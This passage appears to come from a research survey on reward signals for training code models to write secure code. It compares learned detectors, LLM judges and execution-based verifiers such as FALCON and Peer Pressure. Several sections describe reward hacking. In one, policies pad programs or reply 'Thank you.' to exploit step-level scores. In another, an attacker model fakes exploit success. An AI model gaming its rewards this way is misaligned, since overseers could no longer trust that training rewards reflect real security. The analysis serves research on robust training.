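On complete functions, SecCodePRM was 72% accurate for four of SVEN's weakness types: out-of-bounds reads, integer overflows, use of freed memory and null pointer dereferences. With equal numbers of vulnerable and secure functions, that means a reward gap of 0.44. LLMxCPG, a detector that combines two 32-billion-parameter models with static analysis, was 60% accurate, a gap of 0.20. The sample is small, since SVEN's whole test set has only 83 vulnerable and 83 secure functions across nine weakness types.

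On complete programs from PreciseBugs, SecCodePRM had an F1 of 0.59, with a precision of 0.53 and a detection rate of 0.67. The next best detector had an F1 of 0.48. The false alarm rate these scores imply depends on the proportion of vulnerable programs, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its random-guessing baseline has a precision of 0.20, which implies that a fifth of the programs were vulnerable. In that case, the false alarm rate was about 15% and the reward gap about 0.52. But the paper describes a test set with almost equal numbers of vulnerable and secure programs. If that is right, the false alarm rate was about 59% and the reward gap only about 0.08.

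The argument for early feedback depends most on scores for unfinished code. When SecCodePRM labeled individual steps in SVEN without the rest of the program, it detected 56% of the vulnerable ones with a precision of 45%, so more than half of its warnings were false. The best general language model in the comparison, GPT-oss-120B, detected about 16%. On ReposVul, a dataset built from whole repositories, SecCodePRM's F1 for steps was only 24%.

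The paper reports a step-level F1 on PreciseBugs of 90% in its results table but 100% in its text. Either figure is hard to reconcile with 0.59 for complete programs from the same benchmark. The paper also reports getting 94% of PrimeVul pairs right.

### Where labels from patches go wrong

A patch that fixes a vulnerability may also rename a variable, tidy the formatting or fix an unrelated bug. If the labels come from comparing the code before and after the patch, all the code it changed is labelled vulnerable, and a scorer trained on those labels may learn to penalise an old variable name.

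Missing code is harder to label. Suppose a function returns `items[index]` without checking that the index is within bounds. The patch only inserts a check above that line, so the vulnerable version has no altered line to mark. The label could go on the return statement, which is wrong only because no check comes before it. A scorer with access to the preceding code could learn to distinguish checked returns from unchecked ones. But if the function fails to release memory before it ends, there may be no faulty step until the last one.

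Quan and colleagues argue that vulnerabilities rarely come from a single token and more often come from missing logic, insufficient checks or misused resources. Their system therefore spreads the penalty for a vulnerability over the whole program.

Even when the patch changes exactly the faulty lines, the code before them may not be enough to show the fault. One example in *SecCodePRM* is a password-change service that replied to malformed packets with error messages. An attacker could forge the sender's address and so direct the replies to another machine. The fix changes four `goto` statements to jump to an error handler that only cleans up, instead of one that sends a reply. SecCodePRM identified the flaw, which the baselines missed. In a function like this, though, the handlers normally come at the end, so a model scoring the first `goto` as it is written would have little evidence beyond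 the handler's name.

### Whether step scores make training cheaper

The best evidence that step scores speed up training comes from mathematics. Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models using only a process reward model's step scores as the reward, and compared this with rewarding correct final answers. On the Qwen2.5-Math models, training with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates.

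The weighted sum was essential to this result. Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards, but when Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores, training collapsed by step 25 because the policy had learned to write high-scoring preliminary reasoning without solving the problem. A policy could exploit security scores in the same way. In the customer lookup, every extra harmless step would add 0.9 to the total, so a policy could compensate for an injectable query by padding the program. Padding gains almost nothing under the weighted sum at the temperature Cheng and colleagues used, 0.1.

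The weighted sum only delayed the problem. With step scores as the sole reward, the policy's rewards kept rising after training step 270 while its answers got sharply worse. The policy had started to produce irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing. The reward model scored these highly because its grade for each step does not depend on whether anything follows. A security scorer could likewise give a high score to a program that stops after a few harmless lines. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiment and gave the best results.

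The nearest evidence for secure code comes from Quan and colleagues' token rewards. Their judge marks tokens only after the program is finished, so the method helps assign credit but can't guide the model early in writing. Token rewards produced a gain of about four CWEval tasks, with or without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. In one task, the program had to return −1 for an invalid array index. The policy trained with token rewards wrote code that did this, while the policy trained without them wrote code that shut the whole program down.

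This doesn't show that finer-grained rewards were responsible, because the runs without token rewards also had no judge and so lacked its security knowledge. To separate the two effects, Quan and colleagues would have needed a run in which the same judge gave each program a single score.

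## The case for a language model as security judge

A general language model needs only a prompt to score code, whereas SecCoderX and SecCodePRM both needed thousands of labelled examples first. *GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to answer with only a 1 if a piece of code is unsafe or a 0 if it is safe. The prompt names no programming language or type of weakness, so it works with any program a policy might write.

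A judge can also read the task, which may reveal risks that the code alone doesn't. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present BRACE, a system built to help models write safer code. Before any code exists, BRACE prompts a language model to list the weaknesses that the task is likely to provoke. On CWEval's 119 tasks, Google's Gemma-4-31B included the benchmark's CWE for the task in its first three predictions 58% of the time. The figure rises to 69% if direct parents and children of that CWE in the catalogue also count.

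Supporters of judges also expect them to improve as general models do, without anyone collecting new labels. The BRACE experiment somewhat supports this. Gemma-3-12B identified the correct CWE for 22% of tasks and its larger successor for 58%, while Qwen3-8B did so for 33% and Qwen3.6-27B for 49%. But the newer models are also larger, and progress was uneven, since Qwen3-14B did worse than Qwen3-8B.

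Some weaknesses are hard to test for. A test for command injection can supply a host name followed by a command that creates a file, then check whether the file exists. No similar test works for a function that hashes passwords with an outdated algorithm, because the function returns the expected hash for every input. A reader who knows the algorithm is weak would spot the problem immediately.

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 98 cases based on real vulnerabilities at Alibaba. The benchmark runs attacks wherever a test can give an unambiguous result, as for SQL injection or memory errors, and uses a panel of language models to judge weak cryptography, hard-coded secrets and leaked information. Those types account for only about six of the 98 cases, all in Java. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for using judges to fill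 gaps in testing than for replacing tests with judges.

### Turning an answer into a reward

The simplest reward is one minus the model's answer to GoodVibe's question, so code judged safe ("0") earns 1 and code judged unsafe ("1") earns 0. The trainer can compute a finer score from the logits, the numbers the model assigns to "0" and "1" before it picks one. If the logits are 2.0 for "0" and 1.0 for "1", the probability of "safe" is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. This requires access to the logits, and some commercial models return only text.

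A rubric splits the question into parts. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which a judge gives a separate verdict on each of about six attacks per task. The reward would depend heavily on how those verdicts are combined. The Python programs that GPT-5 wrote resisted 73% of the attacks, but only 35% of the programs resisted every attack. Rewarding the share of attacks resisted would give high rewards to programs that are still vulnerable, but rewarding only programs that resist every attack would leave many groups with no reward.

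Judges can also compare two rollouts and choose the safer one. Ten rollouts make 45 pairs, and each rollout's reward could be the share of comparisons it wins. This suits GRPO, which uses only reward differences within a group, but a comparison produces a winner even when both programs are vulnerable. If all ten customer lookups concatenate the name into the query, the one with the neatest code might win most of its comparisons and get a positive advantage.

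Finally, several judges can vote. SecCodeBench-V2 uses an odd number of them to avoid ties. If three judges are each wrong 12% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 4% of the time. The improvement is much smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### What the judge has to go on

Judging is easier with a reference. A judge grading a detector's report on a known vulnerability can compare the report with the public description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Neither exists for a program that a policy has just written. At best, the judge might have an attack and a record of what the program did under it.

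DualGauge runs each program in an isolated container and records which statements execute. The judge, GPT-5 nano, then receives the code, the attack input, the output, the execution record and a description of what the attack must not achieve. In one case, a program tried to confine users to a directory with Python's `os.path.join`, which discards the base directory if the user supplies an absolute path. The execution record showed the program listing `/usr/bin`, so the attack had succeeded.

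Patir and colleagues tested the judge on 307 cases that two people had labelled. It wrongly passed 16 cases and wrongly failed 20. Only 153 of the cases concerned security, and the rest concerned function. In the security cases, 89.4% of the programs that the judge accepted were secure, and it accepted 85.7% of the secure programs. (Patir and colleagues call these precision and recall, counting a pass as a "positive".) These figures are consistent with a set of 55 vulnerable and 98 secure programs in which the judge accepted 10 vulnerable programs and flagged 14 secure ones. That would give a detection rate of 82%, a false alarm rate of 14% and a reward gap of 0.68.

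The judge's performance varied widely between weaknesses. It did well on input validation, with an F1 of 0.92 over 48 cases. On SQL injection, its precision was 60% and its recall 100% over five cases, so it must have accepted all five, including two that were vulnerable. Five cases are too few to establish an error rate, but SQL injection is one of the best-known weaknesses and the one in the customer lookup, and the judge missed it even when given the attack and the execution record.

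Changing the prompt had a modest effect. Patir and colleagues tried four versions on the security cases:

| Instruction to the judge | Accepted programs that were secure | Secure programs accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 89.4% | 85.7% | 0.875 |
| Write out the reasoning first | 87.4% | 88.3% | 0.878 |
| Assume a worst-case attacker | 86.4% | 81.7% | 0.840 |
| One short question, no rubric | 85.9% | 83.2% | 0.845 |

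When asked to be strict, the judge rejected more of the secure programs, and the programs it accepted were slightly less likely to be secure. The short question did nearly as well as the full rubric, which suggests that the evidence matters more than the instructions, as Patir and colleagues conclude.

Using a stronger judge barely helped. Over all 307 cases, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.895 for GPT-5 nano and 0.891 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus's precision and recall imply that it wrongly passed 9 cases and wrongly failed 27, the same total number of errors as GPT-5 nano. Patir and colleagues explain that the judge only has to decide whether a given attack succeeded, and extra capability adds little on such a narrow question. This weakens the argument that judges will keep improving with each new model, at least for judges that already have good evidence.

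These results also show why voting among models may help less than expected. GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.7 come from different companies, yet their reported agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.739) implies that they gave different answers in about 40 cases. Each made 36 errors, so both must have been wrong in about 16 cases. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about four. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the human labels, but a panel that included both models would still have trouble correcting the errors they share.

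A common worry is that judges favour code from their own family of models. GPT-5 nano was stricter with GPT code, wrongly accepting about 10% of the insecure code written by GPT models and about 20% of that written by others. GPT-5 with medium effort agreed with the human labels better on its own code (an F1 of 0.979 over 31 cases) than on other code (0.894). Patir and colleagues call this a mild self-preference, but it could also mean that GPT-5's code was easier to grade. The 20% figure is probably more relevant to training, since the policies in this field are mostly open models such as Qwen and CodeLlama.

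The judge's errors hardly affect DualGauge's ranking of models. In thousands of simulations with verdicts flipped at the measured error rates, the top model stayed first at least 98.7% of the time. But the ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, while a GRPO update compares perhaps ten programs.

### Frontier models without a reference

Most rollouts have no prepared attack, so a judge used as a reward often has to work from the code alone. Xu and colleagues tested three prompted commercial models this way on 800 snippets from CyberNative, a dataset that pairs a secure and an insecure answer to each coding question. The table converts their counts into rates and also includes two static analysers and a small Qwen model that they fine-tuned for the job.

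| Grader | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 37.5% | 37.0% | 0.01 |
| Insecure Code Detector | 69.5% | 47.8% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 91.3% | 76.3% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet, prompted | 89.8% | 67.0% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 88.0% | 61.8% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 6.0% | 0.91 |

The prompted models found about nine in ten of the vulnerable snippets, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. GPT-5.5 accepted only 130 of the 800 snippets, and 95 of those were secure. As rewards, the prompted models would have been about as informative as the rule-based Insecure Code Detector. GPT-5.2 also tended to flag secure code in Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairwise test.

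The false alarm rates may overstate the problem. CyberNative's secure answers avoid a particular flaw but may contain others. A model asked an open question about safety might flag a real flaw that the label doesn't cover, or a missing check that belongs elsewhere in the program. Xu and colleagues also turned off optional reasoning for the commercial models in their code-writing experiments. If they did the same for the judges, the results understate what these models can do.

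The results also understate how well language models can find vulnerabilities. The same study used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write code but not to judge it. Thang and colleagues mention Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Codex Security, which search existing codebases for vulnerabilities, check what they find and help fix it. A system that can look up where a value comes from and test whether a suspected flaw is real has a much better chance of finding vulnerabilities than a model that reads one snippet once. But it also takes far longer per program, which matters when training needs a million verdicts.

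### Small judges with some tuning

The fine-tuned Qwen model in the table has only 0.6 billion parameters, yet its reward gap is more than three times that of the best prompted model. Thang and colleagues saw a similar effect with a judge built on the same base model. Averaged over C++ and Java, fine-tuning reduced its false alarm rate from over 50% to under 16%, with a detection rate of 95%.

This model learned what counts as a vulnerability from labelled code, much as SecCoderX's reward model did, although both teams call it an LLM judge. Its success is therefore better evidence for learned detectors than for the idea that a judge needs no labels. It may also have learned CyberNative's conventions, since Xu and colleagues describe that dataset as matching the model's training data.

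Xu and colleagues tested this on 142 human-labelled Python programs written by language models. The fine-tuned model caught 47 of the 60 vulnerable programs and flagged 10 of the 82 secure ones, so its reward gap fell from 0.91 to 0.66. That is still far better than the Insecure Code Detector (0.23) or CodeQL, which flagged a larger share of the secure programs than of the vulnerable ones. But they cross-checked the human labels with three language models, which could have biased the labels towards language models' judgments. They also left the prompted commercial models out of this test, so it can't show whether those models raise fewer false alarms on generated code.

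Safety rates from such judges can also vary greatly between experiments. Thang and colleagues reported that 80% of the Java programs from Qwen3-8B were safe after GoodVibe training. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training on the same dataset and graded the results with a judge built on the same base model, they got 26%. For the four models that both teams tested, Xu and colleagues' Java results were 30 to 55 points lower, although the C++ results differed by less than 7 points. The teams may have split the data or limited program length differently, and the two judges may not be identical. Comparing judge-based scores from different papers is therefore risky.

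BRACE's gain is smaller in executed tests than in the fine-tuned judge's scores, which is another reason to treat those scores with caution. On CyberNative, which the judge graded, the average safety rate of four open models was 34% when the prompt simply asked for secure code and 91% with BRACE's advice about likely weaknesses. On CWEval, which runs the code, the share of tasks for which at least one of ten programs passed the security test rose from 58% to 70% for the same four models. The tasks and the scoring differ, so the two gains needn't match. Still, the executed tests confirm only that BRACE helps, while the judge's 91% would suggest that it nearly solves the problem.

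### Faults that neither writer nor judge can see

A judge is least useful for flaws that neither the policy nor the judge recognises. The judge would accept every rollout with such a flaw, so training would not discourage it.

Xu and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which a model reviews its own work. The model wrote a program, described what was wrong with it and how to fix it, and then repaired it in a fresh conversation. Averaged over four models and three languages, this raised the safety rate from 18% to 55%. The same models reached 91% with BRACE, because they received advance guidance from Gemma-4-31B on which weaknesses to avoid.

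The gap was widest for Qwen3-8B in Python, where self-review raised the safety rate only from 11% to 19%, compared with 91% under BRACE. Qwen3-8B reached 77% when given just the numbers and names of three likely CWEs, so most of the difference doesn't come from BRACE's written security advice. The model could evidently write most of the safe versions but often failed to detect that they were needed. The experiment doesn't separate failures to find a flaw from failures to repair it, and the fine-tuned judge graded all the results.

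DualGauge's failures include code whose flaws are hard to spot by reading. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that had failed to control their input, and nine contained a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden strings. The guards looked reasonable but missed the attack. To notice this, a reader would have to think of an input that the writer had overlooked. Comments can make this even harder, since a judge that reads the code also reads the writer's claims about it.

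A larger judge from a different model family should miss fewer of the vulnerabilities that the policy misses. Giving the judge evidence of the attack also helps, because it no longer has to work out the attack on its own. But someone has to write those attacks, which brings back much of the work that judges were supposed to save.

### Judges as training rewards

DualGauge, SecCodeBench-V2, BRACE and GoodVibe all use their judges to grade results, so their agreement figures come from code written by models that were not trained to score well with those judges. Quan and colleagues, however, include a reference-free judge in the training reward.

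Adding that judge produced about four more working, secure programs on CWEval. This is encouraging because the result comes from running tests, but the gain is small, and the judge and the policy it graded both came from the Qwen family.

Cost and time are further obstacles. DualGauge spent an average of $6.24 on the language models that ran and judged 307 programs, or about 2 cents per program. At that price, running and judging the 1.2 million rollouts in SecCoderX's training would cost about $24,000. Time could be the bigger problem, since DualGauge took about 50 minutes to process the 307 programs with 50 parallel workers. At that speed, 1.2 million programs would take more than four months. A judge that only reads the code would be faster and cheaper, but it would lose the evidence from running the programs, on which DualGauge's agreement with human reviewers was based.

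## The case for rewarding only executed evidence

DualGauge's judge was fairly reliable because it had a record of what each attack did. Some researchers go further and argue that a program should lose reward only if it does something unsafe when run. Le and colleagues argue that if a change in appearance is enough to satisfy a grader, "optimization learns the detector's preferences instead of removing the vulnerability".

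A demonstrated violation consists of an input, a record of what the program did with it, and the reason that behaviour was unsafe. Anyone who doubts the violation can run the input again, and running it on the repaired program shows whether the repair stopped that attack. A verdict based only on source code can't be checked this way because it doesn't include an input to run.

Researchers already widely use execution to reward working code. Security is harder to check this way, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, because a functional test has a known correct output, while an attack may succeed only on one unusual input and without causing a crash.

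### One path traversal bug under three graders

Suppose a policy writes this function to return files from an upload folder:

```python
BASE = "/srv/uploads"

def read_upload(name):
    path = os.path.abspath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
    if not path.startswith(BASE):
        raise ValueError("outside upload folder")
    return open(path).read()
```

The check stops `../../etc/passwd`, which resolves to `/etc/passwd`. It doesn't stop `../uploads-private/key.txt`, because `/srv/uploads-private/key.txt` also starts with `/srv/uploads`. This is path traversal, CWE-22.

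A learned detector receives the code and perhaps the CWE to look for. Its training data may well include patches that fixed path traversal by adding a similar check, so the detector could easily accept the function. The policy would then get the full security reward for a faulty check.

An LLM judge may be able to describe this kind of mistake, but to detect it here, it has to consider a neighbouring folder whose name begins with "uploads". Even if it flags the function, it might also flag the corrected version, as GPT-5.2 often did in the pairwise test.

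An executed test puts a file containing a unique marker in `/srv/uploads-private`, calls the function with the malicious name and finds the marker in the result. Changing the check to `path.startswith(BASE + "/")` makes the same call raise an error. But the original function would have passed a test that tried only `../../etc/passwd`, and the corrected function still follows symbolic links, the same problem as in SecCoderX's build-folder task. The executed test's evidence is firm but covers only the attacks it includes.

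### How FALCON separates attack from judgment

FALCON, the system that Le and colleagues built, has one component propose attacks and another judge the results. It works as follows:

1. FALCON picks out the functions, methods and classes that the new code changes.
2. A language model, the attacker, writes 5 to 10 short scripts for each one. Each script, called a probe, sets up a situation, calls the target with one hostile input and prints what happened.
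3. FALCON discards probes that tamper with the target or fake the result.
4. It runs the others in a sandbox and records a trace, which includes the input, the return value, exceptions, side effects and the calls made.
5. A verifier decides whether the trace shows a violation.

The attacker is not allowed to state an expected output or a verdict, because language models are unreliable at specifying correct outcomes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that, for ordinary code changes, 61.9% of the tests language models wrote to strengthen weak test suites failed on the known correct solution.

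A careless probe can also make secure code look vulnerable. For `read_upload`, a probe might open the private file itself and print the marker, or replace the function with its own version. FALCON parses each probe before running it and rejects those that redefine the target or perform the sensitive operation themselves. After the run, it checks the call records to confirm that the target ran and caused the suspicious event. In tests on real repositories, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, and most of the rejections came after the run. The first check is weaker outside Python, where it matches text patterns and can miss unusual ways of replacing the target.

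The verifier first looks for crashes caused by memory errors. It then applies 21 detectors, which are hand-written rules about behaviour rather than learned models. The path traversal detector fires if the target reads, writes or returns a marker planted outside the permitted folder. The SQL injection detector fires if the attacker's text appears in the raw query rather than as a separate parameter, so it would catch the concatenated customer lookup. A language model judges only the traces that these rules leave undecided. It receives the trace and the public task description but not the code.

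FALCON leaves the language model's verdict out of its training reward. The security reward is 0 if a crash or a detector shows a violation and 1 otherwise. Le and colleagues chose this rule because false alarms would repeatedly penalise correct code and encourage overly defensive programs. The drawback is that a rollout gets the full security reward even if the traces are inconclusive or FALCON has rejected every probe. Unit tests determine the other half of the total reward, so a policy would gain little by breaking the function to escape the probes.

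### Judging code and judging behaviour

Le and colleagues compared graders on code that three GPT models wrote for CWEval. They ran the code on CWEval's test inputs, whose correct verdicts were known, and gave some graders the source code and others the execution traces. The reward gaps below are calculated from the published rates.

| Grader | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
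| CodeQL on source code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 on source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash on source code | 73.1% | 37.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 on traces | 99.8% | 23.9% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash on traces | 71.0% | 3.5% | 0.67 |
| FALCON's crash check alone | 68.3% | 2.2% | 0.66 |
| Crash check and detectors | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Full verifier with GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 2.7% | 0.97 |

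GPT-5.2's reward gap more than tripled with traces, which strongly supports the claim that observed behaviour is easier to judge than code. The fixed rules did even better, and adding a language model to them made little difference. Le and colleagues report that they wrote the rules from the CWE catalogue and did not tune them on benchmark results.

CWEval supplied the attacks, so these figures measure only the verifier, not how often FALCON would find a suitable attack on its own. CWEval also favours this approach, because a test can expose every weakness in it by running the code.

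The attacker is the weaker component. When GPT-5.4 attacked programs it had written for CWEval's 119 tasks, a single probe per task exposed violations in 24 programs. Asking for 5 to 10 probes per task raised this to 43, and 10 to 20 raised it to 48. A smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, never exposed violations in more than 20 programs. Naming the right CWE did not help GPT-5.4, and naming a wrong one reduced its success rate from 27% to 17%. Naming the right CWE does seem to have helped SecCoderX's detector.

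### What FALCON's feedback does for code models

Most of the evidence for FALCON comes from repair without any training. A model writes a program and FALCON attacks it. If an attack succeeds, the model receives the attack with its trace and tries again, for up to five rounds. The coding model also serves as the attacker and the trace judge. The benchmark's tests stay hidden until the end.

The table shows how many of CWEval's 119 tasks each model solved with a program that was both working and secure.

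| Coding model | Without FALCON | With FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 63 (52.9%) | 92 (77.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 (61.3%) | 103 (86.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 (62.2%) | 104 (87.4%) |

These gains are far larger than those SecCoderX or SecCodePRM achieved on the same benchmark, though repair adds several model calls per program and a trained policy needs only one. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gains, because the same repair loop achieved much less with other security signals. Each model also found many of its own vulnerabilities once it could try attacks and observe the results, which bears on the worry that a model can't detect its own mistakes.

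On SecCodeBench-V2, Le and colleagues report gains of 22.5 to 24.0 percentage points for the same three models. The gains varied by language. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 50% to 92% in Python but only from 57% to 58% in C++.

Repository work proved much harder. SusVibes is a benchmark of 186 Python tasks covering 77 CWEs, in which an agent edits existing projects. The reference solutions average 172 edited lines, compared with 10 in CWEval. Le and colleagues tested three agent harnesses, the software through which a model reads files, runs commands and submits changes. Averaged over the harnesses, the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard changed as follows:

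| Coding model | Without FALCON | With FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 24.9% |

That is about six to nine more tasks per model. With GPT-5.4, the score rose from 17.7% to 22.6% in SWE-agent, from 28.5% to 32.8% in OpenCode and from 14.5% to 20.4% in Claude Code, so changing the harness made more difference than adding FALCON. Functional correctness barely changed, falling in only one of the twelve combinations of model and harness, by a single task. But about three quarters of the tasks still failed the security standard with FALCON, so its attacks must have missed many flaws or the agents must have failed to repair them.

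### Attackers and reviewers trained together

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses execution to train a code reviewer. One model, Red, writes patches with hidden weaknesses, and the reviewer, Blue, is trained to spot them. Blue never runs the code, so it is a learned detector, but its training labels come from working exploits instead of old security fixes.

Before training, Pahwa and colleagues prepared a copy of a real web application, a bookmark manager, with 60 places where a known type of weakness could be introduced. They kept a place only if an existing exploit worked on the weakened version and failed on the original. They finalized these exploits in advance because a policy that wrote its own could earn rewards by writing one that always reports success.

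In each round, Red receives a working patch for a development task, such as adding a tag filter to a list. Its assignment is either to hide one weakness in the patch or to make a harmless edit of similar size. The result must build, pass the tests and still complete the task. An exploit must then succeed if the assignment was to add a weakness, and fail if it was not. Red gets nothing if any check fails. Otherwise its reward is

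R = 1 − q

where q is the average confidence that four frozen versions of Blue have in the correct verdict. Red therefore earns more for valid patches that Blue misjudges.

Each side is a population of four variants of the same base model. Two Red variants get the same assignment, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the other's, so the assignment's difficulty cancels out. For example, if Blue's average confidence is 0.68 for one patch and 0.32 for the other, the rewards are 0.32 and 0.68, and the advantages are −0.36 and +0.36. Blue trains on the same patches and earns more for confident, correct verdicts. Every 50 rounds, a modified copy of stronger variants replaces the weakest variant on each side, which helps keep the population from settling on a single trick.

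Pahwa and colleagues tested Blue on four applications it had not trained on. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of secure code accepted. The reward gap is twice this figure, minus 1.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on public vulnerability data | 59.3% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without further training | 60.4% | 0.21 |
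| Blue trained against a fixed Red | 60.8% | 0.22 |
| One Red and one Blue trained together | 61.4% | 0.23 |
| Populations trained together | 64.8% | 0.30 |

Reinforcement learning against a fixed Red improved on the fine-tuned model by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.5 when Red kept adapting, probably because Blue learned one attacker's patterns. Tests against the original opponents confirm that both sides improved. Red's success at evading the original Blue rose from 19% to 37%, while Blue's accuracy against the original Red rose from 62% to 89%. Red's success against the current Blue stayed near 14%, so scores from the game alone would not have shown this progress.

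Blue's balanced accuracy was 87.0% on the application used for training, which gives a reward gap of 0.74. The gap fell to 0.30 on unseen applications, so labels from exploits don't by themselves produce a detector that works well on other applications. Pahwa and colleagues did not use Blue to train a code-writing model, so their results support execution as a source of labels more than as the only reward for secure code.

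They also compared static analysis with exploits on 600 patches. An exploit worked on 409 of the patches, and the analyser missed 19 of these (4.6%). No exploit worked on the other 191, but the analyser flagged 35 of them (18.3%). If the reward had been based on the analyser's output, Red could have earned credit for weaknesses that no exploit could trigger. Some of the 35 patches may still have been vulnerable in a way the prepared exploits didn't test.

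### Three objections to executed evidence

The obvious objection to rewarding only executed evidence is the effort of writing tests. Wu and colleagues call comprehensive functional tests "often infeasible" for a large, varied set of prompts, and security tests raise the same problem.

FALCON partly answers this, since a model writes the attacks and the same rules can judge any program. For reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B wrote a fixed set of probes for each task before training, and the verdicts during training needed no model calls. But this covered only 655 tasks, all of which already had unit tests, compared with 24,000 prompts for SecCoderX. Each new task would also need an environment to run the code. If probes are reused, a policy may learn to resist those particular inputs. Blue's weak results against a fixed Red make that a serious concern, though they come from a different kind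 of task.

*Peer Pressure* saves work by using one exploit harness for many patches to the same application. This suits training a reviewer but doesn't help with thousands of unrelated coding requests. Even with one application, building and testing patches took most of the training time.

Another objection is that a failed attack doesn't prove a program secure, and neither system overcomes this. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a "secure" verdict means only that no accepted probe exposed a violation. More and stronger probes reduce the problem, but a program whose vulnerabilities go undetected still gets the full reward. In *Peer Pressure*, each exploit confirms only the weakness type it was written for, so a patch labelled clean may contain another flaw.

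A language model can't reliably certify that tests are good enough. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a judge decided whether new tests would catch wrong programs that the old tests accepted. Execution could check 61 of its positive verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. This supports checking the tests by execution, but it also shows that an executed reward can be wrong when its tests are weak.

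The last objection is that some weaknesses leave no sign when the code runs. FALCON narrows this category because its detectors can inspect the permissions of a new file, the size of a cryptographic key or a returned value that reveals a forbidden algorithm. They could therefore catch some outdated password hashing if the task forbids the algorithm. No detector covers predictable random numbers or passwords written into the source code, and the trace judge can't read the code to find them.

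*Peer Pressure* shows that execution can also test for some faults in an application's logic. Its larger version added six applications and weaknesses such as missing permission checks, altered prices and reused single-use tokens. Blue's accuracy on broken authorisation in unseen applications rose from 61.7% to 69.0%. Pahwa and colleagues still exclude flaws that depend on a particular state, need several steps or build up over several commits.

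## How accurate detectors are on realistic, deduplicated data

A learned detector might catch faults that leave no sign when code runs. Its value as a reward depends on its accuracy, which researchers have disagreed about for years. By 2020, published detectors had accuracies of up to 95%, but these scores fell sharply when other researchers tested the same detectors on more realistic code.

### How duplicates inflated early scores

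*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four well-known detectors, most of them trained on artificial or simplified examples. ReVeal, a new dataset built for the test, has 18,169 functions from the Chromium browser and Debian's Linux kernel. About 9% of them are vulnerable.

VulDeePecker, one of the four detectors, had an F1 of 85.4% in its own paper but 12.2% on ReVeal. Its precision on ReVeal was 11%, hardly better than picking functions at random. Across the detectors and two real-world datasets, F1 dropped by an average of 73% of its published value. Retraining on the new data helped, but F1 was still 54% below the published values.

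Duplicates were part of the problem. VulDeePecker extracts only the lines related to a risky operation, such as an array access, and replaces most names with generic ones. Calls such as `copy_name(dst, src)` and `copy_path(out, in)` can both become `FUNC1(VAR1, VAR2)`. After this step, 67% of the samples in VulDeePecker's original data were duplicates. A random split puts many of them in both the training and test sets, so the detector can classify test samples correctly by memorizing the training data. Real code contains fewer repeats, but VulDeePecker's processing still turned 26% of the samples in ReVeal, a dataset of real code, into duplicates.

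Duplicates don't explain the whole drop, because ReVeal also has more complex code and a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which lowers F1 by itself. A detector with a low F1 on such data can still provide a usable reward. Chakraborty and colleagues' own detector had an F1 of 41% on ReVeal, but it found 61% of the vulnerable functions with a precision of 31%. That implies a false alarm rate of about 14% and a reward gap of 0.47.

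Later detectors also performed worse on realistic data. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) tested four of them, including the transformer-based LineVul, on complete source code from ten projects, and F1 fell by up to 91 percentage points.

### How PrimeVul was built

PrimeVul, the dataset that Ding and colleagues released in 2024, tackles duplicates, wrong labels, dates and class balance together. They built it in four steps:

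1. They merged the security fixes from four older datasets, BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out a fifth, Devign, because many of its commits had nothing to do with security.
2. They stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function, computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of the remaining text, and kept one function per hash.
3. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that the security commit changed, or if the National Vulnerability Database's description of the flaw pointed to it. The description had to name either the function or its file, and in the second case the commit must have changed no other function in that file. The patched versions and the unchanged functions from the same commits became the secure examples.
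4. They sorted everything by commit date. The oldest 80% became the training set, the next 10% the validation set and the newest 10% the test set, with all functions from one commit kept together.

The second step matters because 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, a popular benchmark, were exact copies of training functions, as were 18.9% of those in CVEfixes. DiverseVul had already been deduplicated, but 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions were still copies because a single extra space changes a function's hash.

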